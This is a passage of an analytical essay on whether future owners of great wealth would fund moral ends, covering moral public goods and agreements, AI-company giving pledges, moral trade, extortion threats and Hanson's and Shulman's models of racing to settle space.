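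| Wealth | Share given by the first owner | Share given by the second owner |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million | 90% | 0% |
| $10 billion | 99.9% | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 99.999% | 99% |
| $1 quadrillion | 99.999999% | 99.999% |

In this model, people with only a faint wish to do good would still devote nearly all of a large enough fortune to it.

The conclusion changes if an owner also has a selfish want that never wears off. Forethought's 2025 essay on convergence gives several examples. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want as many copies of himself as possible, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. If *s* is spending on such a want and each dollar of it adds *b*, the owner maximises

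log(*c*) + *b* × *s* + *a* × *m*

If *b* is greater than *a*, a dollar spent on copies or galaxies is always worth more to him than a dollar spent on moral ends, so he gives nothing however rich he becomes. If *a* is greater, he spends nothing on copies or galaxies, so a tiny difference between the two numbers can change how almost the whole fortune is spent.

Rivalry could have the same effect. If two owners each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, neither will ever have enough. Other owners might spend without limit on an ideology they have never questioned without doing any good.

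Moral spending may also have diminishing returns for the person doing it. An owner who maximises log(*c*) + *k* × log(*m*), where *c* is her spending on herself and *m* is her moral spending, gives away the fraction *k*/(1 + *k*) at every level of wealth. If *k* is 0.064, she gives away about 6% whether she has $10 million or $1 quadrillion. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor write in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) that fixed fractions match how people typically behave now. Learning that some charities do a huge amount of good per dollar very rarely leads people to move more of their spending to charity.

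All these owners care about both themselves and others. Yet with enough wealth, they would give away almost everything, almost nothing or 6%, depending on how quickly each kind of spending loses its appeal as they spend more on it.

### What billionaires give now

Billionaires' current giving is the closest thing to a test of how much owners would spend on moral ends. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5% after inflation. They give about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income and 0.3% of their wealth. Within rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a larger share than others, and may give a smaller one.

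Billionaire wealth has since grown, rising by 16% in 2025 to $18.3 trillion, according to an Oxfam estimate cited in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). That increase of about $2.5 trillion is 50 times what billionaires give in a year.

These figures are good evidence that most people's selfish wants aren't satisfied even by a luxurious life. If every billionaire were like the first owner in the table, each would give away at least 99% of their fortune.

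But a billionaire who gives 6% of her income might consume 4% and reinvest 90%, in which case she spends more on moral ends than on herself. She might also plan to leave her shares to a foundation, and keep them until then because they let her control her company. Anyone who gave away most of a fortune early has dropped off the list of billionaires, so the list leaves out some of the most generous people.

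The figures would also be the same for someone who will never give and someone who isn't yet rich enough to start. The second owner in the table gives nothing at $10 billion and almost everything at a quadrillion. Nobody has ever been that rich, so there is no record of what such a person does. Forethought treats the billionaires' record as weak evidence that far greater wealth wouldn't raise the share much. It expects owners to spend a larger share altruistically than they do now, but sees no strong reason to expect them to spend most of their resources that way.

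Part of the disagreement is about whether selfish wants can run out. People who think they can are usually picturing a very distant future, perhaps a million years from now, and find it hard to say what a selfish person would still want to buy. They admit that they may just lack imagination. Sceptics point out that people today spend the vast majority of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. People are also much richer than their ancestors were, yet it isn't obvious that they give away a larger fraction of their income. Sceptics expect ordinary consumers to shape the economy more than philosophers will, and they think few consumers want to revise their preferences by reflecting on them.

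The comparison with ancestors is fair, but past growth brought new things to buy as well as higher incomes. A rich man in 1800 couldn't spend his money on flights or heart surgery. New technology will presumably keep adding things to buy, which might include copies of oneself. But an owner will never visit most of a billion galaxies, so unless he values copies or ownership for its own sake, he can get little personal benefit from them. Forethought similarly argues that decisions about distant galaxies will mostly satisfy moral or ideological wants. Owners are therefore more likely to run out of selfish uses for resources in space than for those on Earth, where neighbours can still compete for the same view.

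### Whether patient owners would gain influence

Even if most owners are selfish now, altruists could come to own a larger share of capital. People who care about the distant future have more reason to save, and savings compound. Suppose altruists own 1% of all capital and reinvest everything at 10% a year, while everyone else spends half of their returns. The altruists would own half of all capital after about 99 years. If capital earned 100% a year, as it might in a fast-growing automated economy, this would take about 16 years.

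Altruists might also have more children, or use their political influence to shape a government a century from now. Neither method has preserved anyone's values very well in the past. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, and foundations have a similar problem when new staff bring their own ideas. Machines that kept a founder's goals indefinitely could change this, and patient altruists would then achieve their aims much more reliably.

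Forethought's essay on convergence gives two main reasons why this process might not produce an altruistic future. One is that it takes time. In the example with 10% returns, the altruists own just 2.5% of capital after 20 years. If people make the most important decisions then, and those decisions are permanent, the altruists might never get another chance to increase their share.

Selfish people can be patient too. Someone who expects to live for a billion years, or who wants to fill space with copies of himself, has as much reason to save as someone who wants to help people living a billion years from now. Compounding benefits anyone who saves for the distant future, whatever they want to happen in it. It also benefits people who reinvest forever, and they never spend their wealth on any end, moral or selfish.

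Risk-taking may have a similar selection effect. People whose wants can be fully satisfied would trade a claim on distant galaxies, which aliens might already occupy, for a smaller but safer holding near Earth. Forethought suggests that people who always want more would take the other side of these trades and end up with most of the resources. Their wants could be moral, such as creating more happy lives, or selfish, such as building more statues of themselves.

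The argument from patience is also hard to combine with the argument from diminishing returns. The altruists' share of capital grows quickly only if selfish people consume much of their income. If selfish people's wants run out and they consume 1% of their returns, their capital grows almost as fast as the altruists'. At a 10% return, altruists who began with 1% of capital would then need about 5,000 years to own half. So the richer everyone becomes, the less altruists gain by saving more, unless selfish people find new things to buy.

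### When everyone wants a good thing but nobody pays for it

Owners might give very little separately but still be willing to give a lot together. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of moral spending, whoever pays for it, as much as one cent spent on themselves. A person who gives $1 alone gets only one cent's worth of satisfaction, so nobody gives. If all 1,000 give $1, each gets $10 worth of satisfaction for the dollar they gave.

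A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries. Paul Christiano coined the term, though Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. Each person would rather pay a share than see nothing happen, but would prefer that the others pay. If 999 people each give a dollar and one person keeps hers, she gets $9.99 worth of satisfaction from their spending, one cent for each dollar, and still has her own dollar.

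Forethought models a world of ten billion people with $100 trillion between them. They can spend it on basics such as food and housing, on simulations of themselves, or on a shared good such as new civilisations full of happy people. The value they get from each extra dollar falls quickly for basics but stays constant for the other two. Each person values a dollar spent on simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, and nobody values simulations of anyone else.

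| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Under an agreement, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared good, because everyone else gives one too. That person values this twice as much as a dollar's worth of simulations. They would even find it worth cutting spending on basics from $400 to $100 per person.

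The threshold for this result is 5 billion participants, and with slightly fewer, the same people would fund no shared good. Forethought thinks people may value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and considers ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible. At lower ratios, a much smaller group could reach a worthwhile agreement.

If this is right, people's generosity matters less. Someone who cares very little about a shared good and someone who cares a lot might both spend almost everything on it. The distribution of ownership would matter more, because a single owner has nobody to make an agreement with.

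### What the agreement depends on

People must share a moral aim to have something to fund together, but they need an agreement only if their selfish aims differ. Not everyone has to share the same moral aim, since any group with a common one can make its own agreement.

For the model to apply, their spending must also respond to what each dollar achieves. People who always give 6% will give 6% even if an agreement makes every dollar do ten billion times as much. This is a serious limit on the model, since people behave roughly this way now. Forethought replies that very rich people would quickly satisfy the wants that weaken as they are met, so even a small unlimited want would determine most of their spending. But that want could be a selfish one that nobody else shares, and people who had it would then give nothing without an agreement.

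If selfish wants do run out, spreading wealth more widely can reduce giving. Suppose 1,000 owners have $10 million each and are all like the first owner in the earlier table. Acting separately, they give nothing. A single such owner with the whole $10 billion would consume $10 million and give away the other 99.9%. The 1,000 owners could match this by agreeing to live on $10,000 each and give away the rest, and they would all be better off by their own standards. In some other cases, Forethought finds that a single owner gives more than even a cooperating group, because the group has to satisfy everyone's selfish wants rather than one person's. But the outcome would then depend entirely on what that one person considered good.

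Someone must also stop people from keeping their money while others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs could prevent this, but a single refusal, perhaps from someone confused or spiteful, would leave the good unfunded. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile, but it gives each person a reason to hope that others will sign instead. In Forethought's calculation for the group of 1,000, where everyone chooses at the same time, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

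Larger groups are more likely to succeed if the gains are big enough. With 100 million people who value moral spending at a thousandth of private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, it succeeds 0.001% of the time, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of satisfaction for $1.

Organisers could pay a small reward to people who sign a contract that then fails, but people could still hope to enjoy the good without paying if the contract succeeds. Advanced technology might make this problem worse by letting people edit their own wants. Someone who saw an agreement coming could then stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask her to pay. If everyone did this, nobody would want an agreement any more, and there wouldn't be one. Forethought has spent less time on arrangements with several rounds, in which people can see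 who has already paid, and accepts that one of these might work.

It concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best mechanism available, even though they force some people to pay for things they don't value. If so, the difficulty of taxing mobile capital would threaten moral spending as well as living standards. Social pressure can also get people to contribute, but it works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, and it may reward gestures that do little good.

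A more speculative solution needs no enforcement. It assumes that the universe contains huge numbers of people who reason much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. If an owner decides to fund a shared good, she has evidence that many of them decide the same. Under *evidential decision theory*, the best act is the one that would be the best news about the world, so she should count all their spending in favour of funding the good. She can't expect to keep her money while they spend theirs, because keeping it would be evidence that they keep theirs too. Even a dictator who owned everything on Earth would have this reason to give. Forethought considers the mechanism potentially very strong, but it works only on owners who accept the theory and believe that their choices are correlated with those of distant strangers. Many philosophers reject the theory, and most billionaires are presumably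 unfamiliar with it.

An agreement also doesn't ensure that people fund the best things. A nationalist who values his nation's good 100 times as much as everyone's would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Humans might favour happy minds like their own over different kinds of minds that could get more joy from the same energy. They might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as empty nature reserves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the gains, since most people's values don't directly conflict. That is reasonable if people judge the results by their own values, but on a fussy view, a popular aim could still miss most of the possible value.

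### Money pledged from AI fortunes

AI companies have already produced several very large fortunes whose owners say they will give most of the money away. The amounts depend heavily on whether one counts what the owners have promised, what they could sell, or what they have spent.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. When Fore reported this in January 2026, *Forbes* estimated that each had $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. Each held about 240 million shares, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their combined stake at about $99 billion at the latest private price and reported that, according to the filing, the pledge is voluntary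 and revocable. At the listing price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge's value grew more than fivefold in under a year, although the founders still promised 80%, and a fall in the share price would reduce it.

A pledge of 80% is far more generous than the billionaires' average, but it doesn't quite fit the argument from diminishing returns. By that argument, an owner whose wants run out keeps a fixed amount and gives a larger percentage as she gets richer. Under the founders' fixed percentage, the amount each keeps has risen from about $740 million to $4 billion. This may mean little, because a round percentage is easy to announce and the founders can always give more than they promised.

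Anthropic's employees could add a lot to spending on moral ends. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company matches their donations by up to three to one. But many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the largest holding. It already owns its stake, so its funds don't depend on anyone keeping a promise to give. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the stake at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. In November 2026, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report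 on a new funding round. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, or somewhat less if the new shares have diluted it. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation of the round from OpenAI.

The Foundation has spent very little of this. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 grants were roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of that year. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). It had earlier committed $25 billion without saying when it would spend the money. The $1 billion would be about 0.3% of the stake's latest value, the same fraction of their wealth that billionaires give each year.

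The best-known estimate of future giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) adds up $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, for a total of $370 billion. If these donors aimed to spend 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. If the companies' valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, they would give closer to $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year, so total American giving would rise by 6% to 17%.

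At the later valuations, the same method gives about $325 billion for the Foundation, $112 billion for the founders and $100 billion for the employees, assuming the employees' total rises in line with Anthropic's value. A tenth of that is about $54 billion a year. The 10% is a guess at what donors would like to spend. American law requires foundations such as Ford to pay out 5% a year, but ICTworks notes that neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's founders have to do so. TNW describes a later figure of $40 billion a year as essentially Ransohoff's model restated, so it offers little independent support. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* finds Ransohoff's 10% reasonable, but warns that the total depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

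Past donors also give some reason for caution. Critics say that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by the very rich to give away most of their wealth, have not yet done so. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom KSL quotes, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

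### Spending now or later

Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *$1 billion is not enough* that the OpenAI Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year whatever it expects to happen. If OpenAI keeps growing quickly, the Foundation will get richer even while spending that much. If AI transforms the world, poverty and disease may disappear, and money saved to fight them would then be wasted. If the Foundation expects OpenAI to falter, it should sell shares while the price is high. It would still control OpenAI after selling, because a special class of shares lets it appoint the board.

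Tobias Häberli replies that spending billions well is very hard for a new organisation. Coefficient Giving, an established grant-maker, directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was its first year above $1 billion. Ransohoff agrees that far too few organisations can use the coming money in the ways these donors are likely to want. The shortage depends on those preferences, since the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, and $50 billion could give 200,000 of them $250,000 each. Davidmanheim suggests that the Foundation could give through existing grant-makers while it hires staff, which would address much of Häberli's concern. Häberli would accept a slow start if the Foundation publicly committed to reaching perhaps 5% a year by 2028.

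Another commenter, Michael Townsend, asks whether a charity would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years. If OpenAI's value grew a hundredfold in that time, each dollar the Foundation granted at the start would otherwise have become $100. The Foundation could still afford some early grants. If it began with $150 billion and gave away $20 billion at the end of each year, after six years of that growth it would have about 89% of what it would have had by giving nothing.

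The choice between spending now and waiting matters more if these companies come to own much of an automated economy. If OpenAI and Anthropic each came to own a tenth of the world's capital, the Foundation, the founders' pledge and Anthropic's public benefit fund would together have a claim on almost 4% of all capital, assuming nobody diluted their stakes or broke the promises. That would be enough to supply most of the world's value if it were used at least 25 times as well as other owners used theirs. The Foundation would give up its part of that influence if it spent its whole stake within ten years, but if it waited, it would have to keep its purpose for decades under a board that Davidmanheim describes as identical to the company's own.

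## Whether trade lets a minority secure most of the value

If altruists owned 4% of all resources and used them perfectly, while everyone else's resources did no good, they would achieve 4% of the possible value on a linear view, where value is proportional to the resources used well. They could achieve much more if the other owners wanted different things and were willing to trade.

### One galaxy for the majority, the rest for the minority

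In an example from Forethought, most people want a common-sense utopia and need only the Milky Way to build it. A small minority are total utilitarians, who value resources equally wherever they are. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want.

Suppose the majority owns 99% of each of 20 billion galaxies but wants only the Milky Way, while the minority owns the other 1% and values all galaxies equally. The minority trades its 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy. The majority gives up claims equivalent to 19.8 billion galaxies, but it now has all of the Milky Way. By its own standards, the minority goes from 1% of the achievable value to all but one part in 20 billion.

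In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) introduced the term for trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they care about much more.

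People with directly opposed aims can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then expect the two political donations together to do as much good as $500 to her campaign alone, so she should prefer the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

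The galaxy deal is so cheap because the majority doesn't mind what happens outside the Milky Way. Moral views are often less tolerant. Krzysztof Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) describes two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that both can keep their holy days. Pelc counts this as ordinary trade because neither cares how the other worships. He defines a moral trade as one in which each side would rather the other shared its beliefs. If most people thought it monstrous to fill a galaxy with identical blissful minds, they might demand a very high price for their claims or refuse to sell.

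### What makes such bargains possible

Groups can gain from trade if they care about different places, times or risks. Some people might value our solar system for its own sake, or want only star systems with rocky planets they could live on. Some might want to help people alive now, while others don't mind when they get resources. A cautious group might sell its claim on a distant galaxy because aliens may already have settled there.

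Forethought expects most of this bargaining to happen before people have spread through space, so they would be trading claims on resources that nobody can use yet. A buyer would have to trust the seller and the seller's descendants to honour the deal when ships reached those resources.

Lack of trust is also the main obstacle to moral trade today, according to Ord. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway, because otherwise her money bought nothing. Checks and deposits can help with the first problem, but a contract can't prove what someone would have done without it. Superintelligent AI might make contracts impossible to break and find deals that people would never have noticed. But it would still be hard to tell whether the owner of an unused galaxy had plans for it or was pretending to raise the price.

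Some moral trades have already happened. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect parts of the Amazon in return. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states exchange votes with Al Gore supporters in safe ones.

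Repledge, a website planned for the 2012 election, was meant to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it never did. Ord presumes that legal doubts stopped it, since the election regulator had split 3–3 on whether to allow it. Pelc reports that the regulator eventually approved the site and that its founder ran out of money.

Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans to find out whether people would accept such deals. He asked them to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone with $100 for the opposite one, and whether they would agree that both should give the money to a charity instead. In the first survey, 86% accepted when the donations were for political parties and 73% when they were for campaigns about abortion. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones accepted a similar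 deal. The most common specific worry was that the other person would break the agreement.

The money was imaginary, so accepting the deal cost nothing. People also became less willing to trade after reading about legislators who trade votes, although Pelc had expected the example to make the idea seem normal. The surveys show that most people don't reject moral trade on principle, but are weak evidence about what people would do with a real fortune.

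### Why trade fails between two linear views

Suppose one owner wants galaxies full of bliss and another wants galaxies full of copies of himself. Both value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, and neither cares where it is. Any galaxy one of them gains, the other loses, so an owner who starts with 1% has nothing to offer for a larger share. A lottery doesn't help either, because on a linear view a 1% chance of everything is worth as much as 1% for certain.

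Views that seem very similar can still leave little room for trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and no single act of worship can honour both. Each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Pelc similarly concludes that people can trade in politics when each has a pet issue that the other hardly cares about, and that such issues become rare when every dispute turns into one between left and right.

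Two people with linear views can still both gain if one use of resources satisfies both. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could create minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each owns half of all resources, and such minds achieve 90% of the greatest possible bliss and 90% of the greatest possible wisdom. By cooperating, each owner gets 90% of what they want instead of 50%. If the minds achieved only 40% of each, the owners would do better apart.

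A small minority has less to gain from such compromises. An owner with 99% of resources won't devote them all to a shared use that achieves only 90% of what she wants. But the minority can compensate her for changes that take very few of her resources. If making her digital workers happy would use up 0.5% of all resources, altruists who own 1% could give her that amount and keep the other half of their resources.

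Whether the altruists should do this depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. If resources devoted entirely to happiness produced 1,000 times as much value as the same resources used for happy workers, they would get five times as much value by spending that 0.5% on happiness themselves.

### How large the altruists' share might be

Altruists with a linear view would therefore do well if few other people wanted resources without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind would be about ten times their share of the whole population when the bargaining takes place. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of the people competing for distant resources.

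If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that about a tenth of all people do. Suppose everyone starts with an equal claim on distant galaxies, and the other nine tenths sell theirs cheaply for things they want closer to home. The buyers would end up with ten times their original share. If altruists were one in 1,000 people, their share of distant resources would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Altruists who started with 4% would get 40%, and they would need to start with 5% to get half. One in a million, the smallest minority that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, would end up with 0.001%.

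The factor of ten is only a guess. Trade would multiply the altruists' share by 100 if 1% of people had linear preferences, but only by two if half did. Hardly anyone wants billions of galaxies today, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which suggests a large factor. But the factor may shrink if great wealth satisfies all but the unlimited wants of selfish people, or if advice from superintelligent AI leads more people to linear views. The calculation also assumes that altruists agree about what is best.

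Altruists might get better terms by bargaining early. A person of modest means might trade a claim on a distant galaxy for a house. Once he has everything he wants on Earth, he may want the galaxy too, perhaps to fill it with copies of himself, and altruists would have nothing cheap left to offer him.

### Threats

Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares about them a great deal. Alice commits to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she may use the resources for something he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. In both cases, Bob would think the world better if Alice had never existed, which he would rarely think about someone who offered him a fair trade.

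Ord describes a milder problem, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because people would stop offering to pay if they came to believe that the offers did more harm than good. But Bob can't protect the animals by refusing to pay if Alice has already bound herself to carry out the threat. Unbreakable contracts would make trade easier, but they could also make threats like Alice's more believable.

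Suppose people spend a share *e* of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, and use everything else perfectly. If a unit of resources spent on threats does *w* times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the value of the future is

(1 − *e*) − *we*

If *e* is 1% and *w* is 1, the future is worth 0.98, so threats remove only 2% of the possible value. If *w* is 100, the future is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. Even half a percent of resources would then stop the future from being mostly great.

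Several things could make *w* large. Suffering might matter more than happiness. Value might have an upper limit but no meaningful lower one. Or terrible experiences might take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones, which would matter even to someone who gave both equal weight.

People with suffering-focused views think preventing extreme suffering is more important than creating happiness. The best argument for this is that a person in agony urgently needs help, while nobody is harmed if a galaxy stays empty and the happy people who could have lived there never exist. On this view, a trade that gives altruists 99% of all galaxies could still be a disaster if some of the remaining 1% contained torment.

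Crawford argues that if people shouldn't expect the future to be good, reducing the risk of astronomical suffering becomes more important relative to preventing extinction. His publisher, the Center on Long-Term Risk, works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, but this argument doesn't depend on weighing suffering more heavily. The small groups of ruthless fanatics that worry him could presumably also make credible threats.

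For someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight, how worrying this is depends on how many threats people would carry out, and nobody has a good estimate. A threat that works never has to be carried out, and people who were known never to give in might receive few threats. But some people would misjudge each other, and others might carry out a threat to make their next one more believable. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied the subject closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

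Altruists could lose a lot even if nobody carried out a threat. People with scruples are less likely to make threats, so extortion would tend to move resources away from them.

Most countries already punish extortion, but their laws mainly protect people from threats to themselves. Alice isn't threatening to hurt Bob, and in many places a farmer may legally treat animals in ways that Bob finds appalling. It is also hard to say when the farmer's offer to stop if paid becomes a threat. Forethought doubts that people with very different values would all accept or obey a law that reliably prevented such threats.

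### What trade achieves on each moral view

The table shows when Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column covers the case where people spend a small but meaningful share of resources carrying out threats.

| Moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with bad subtracted from good first and given similar weight | Likely | Likely |
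| Bounded, with bad subtracted from good first but given much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, with good and bad given similar weight | Uncertain, but unlikely unless one use can satisfy several views | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Linear, with bad given much more weight | Unlikely | Unlikely |

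Preventing threats makes the biggest difference on bounded views. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires large sacrifices. It also recommends giving some resources to views that are easy to satisfy. If one galaxy in 20 billion is enough for people who want common-sense utopia, hardly anyone with a linear view should object to giving them one.

The table is too optimistic about views that count good and bad separately. On those views, even a little misery can spoil the future, and people can cause misery without threatening anyone. For example, an owner might neglect digital workers just because looking after them costs money. Others could pay her to treat the workers well, but they would have to reach every such owner.

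If there are many alien civilisations, a view on which the total value of the universe has an upper limit belongs with the linear views here.

### Rules that could block trade

A majority can forbid what a minority values most. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't want but a minority values highly. A future majority could similarly ban the creation of unfamiliar kinds of minds. If the most valuable experiences required such minds, altruists could own billions of galaxies and still be unable to create those experiences. They might pay the majority to lift the ban, but only if the law allowed exceptions and voters were willing to sell them. People who vote to show loyalty to their own side may refuse a deal that would benefit them.

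The outcome also depends on what would happen without a deal. If a majority could vote to take the altruists' 1% of the Milky Way, it would have no reason to offer anything in return for it.

Trade can help a moral view only if somebody with power holds it. If one person in 1,000 holds the right view and ten people chosen at random control everything, the chance that at least one of the ten holds it is about 1%. If 10,000 people are in control, at least one almost certainly does. Ord thinks trade would probably improve the world even if nobody had exactly the right view, because people's views are likely to cluster around it. This is much less reassuring on a fussy view than on an easygoing one.

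## Whether anyone will be able to direct the surplus

Owners can trade or give away a surplus only if they have one and are free to choose what to do with it. Competition could remove both conditions by forcing owners to spend everything they had on keeping up with rivals or defending against them. If one person or state defeated everyone else, that problem would disappear, but the surplus would then serve only the winner's values.

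### A race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models a wave of settlers spreading through space. They stop at a star, build industry and launch probes towards other stars, where the process repeats. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because property rights would be hard to enforce against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

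If probes travel a distance *x* at speed *v*, and settlers spend a time *s* building at each stop, the frontier advances at an average speed of

*x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*)

If each trip covers 10 light years at half the speed of light and settlers spend 20 years building at each stop, the frontier moves at a quarter of the speed of light. Cutting the building time to 10 years raises this to a third, but the settlers have less industry and can launch fewer probes.

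If a colony launches *N* probes and one in *A* survives the trip, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. When *N*/*A* is 10, the settlers can leave earlier or build faster but riskier probes, and still have successors. Those who do pull ahead and claim the next stars. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1, when settlers at the frontier can't sacrifice any more for speed and still replace themselves on average.

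Settlers would also pay much more for tougher probes. If only one probe in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light year lets one in a million survive, so settlers would pay up to a million times as much for each improved probe.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Settlers would use up whatever supports rapid growth and then move on. Much of the matter and starlight would remain, but hardly anyone would stay to use it.

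This conclusion requires many rounds of settlement, settlers with varied goals, and no way for them to coordinate. Hanson admits that he has barely considered slower settlers who might arrive later with different preferences. In a plain-language version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

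### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast by waiting to create happiness until they had reached the most distant galaxies available to them.

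Waiting barely slows a probe because it only has to carry one extra instruction. A probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a library of technology, so an instruction to create happy lives eventually might add a billionth to its data. The instruction could also tell the probe to obey orders that arrive later. The rest of the probe probably weighs far more than its data, so the extra load might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, which is trivial compared with the effects of chance, such as meteorite impacts.

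In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually stop the slower probes from expanding, because the faster ones would surround them. But the expansion of space puts all but the nearest several billion light years out of reach, so the race would end long before a handicap of a trillionth mattered. The instruction is also unlikely to mutate as genes do, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

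The Eudaimonians would waste some resources too. Early in the race, they might dismantle solar systems to speed up the probes ahead, because arriving sooner would secure more galaxies for happy people. As the reachable universe filled up, burning another star would gain them less, and eventually nothing. Most resources lie far from the starting point. If galaxies are equally common everywhere, only an eighth of them lie within half the maximum distance, so a civilisation that burned everything in that region and nothing beyond it would keep 87.5%. Shulman notes that if the two civilisations split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

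Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about the regions behind the frontier. Settlers can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a tiny share of their resources at stars that have fallen far behind. The people who stay can develop those stars and resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that defending a developed star takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so they could also keep what they had. But their aims might depend on almost arbitrary habits of the first settlers, so a crowded region would not necessarily be a good one.

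Hanson agreed with Shulman that patient settlers who controlled much of the early frontier could end up with many of the resources nobody had used up. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Somebody would also have to build the Eudaimonian probes, and a commenter objected that creating happy strangers does not benefit the builder. Shulman answered that people would find it easier to rally around probes that eventually create something they value than around pure expansion.

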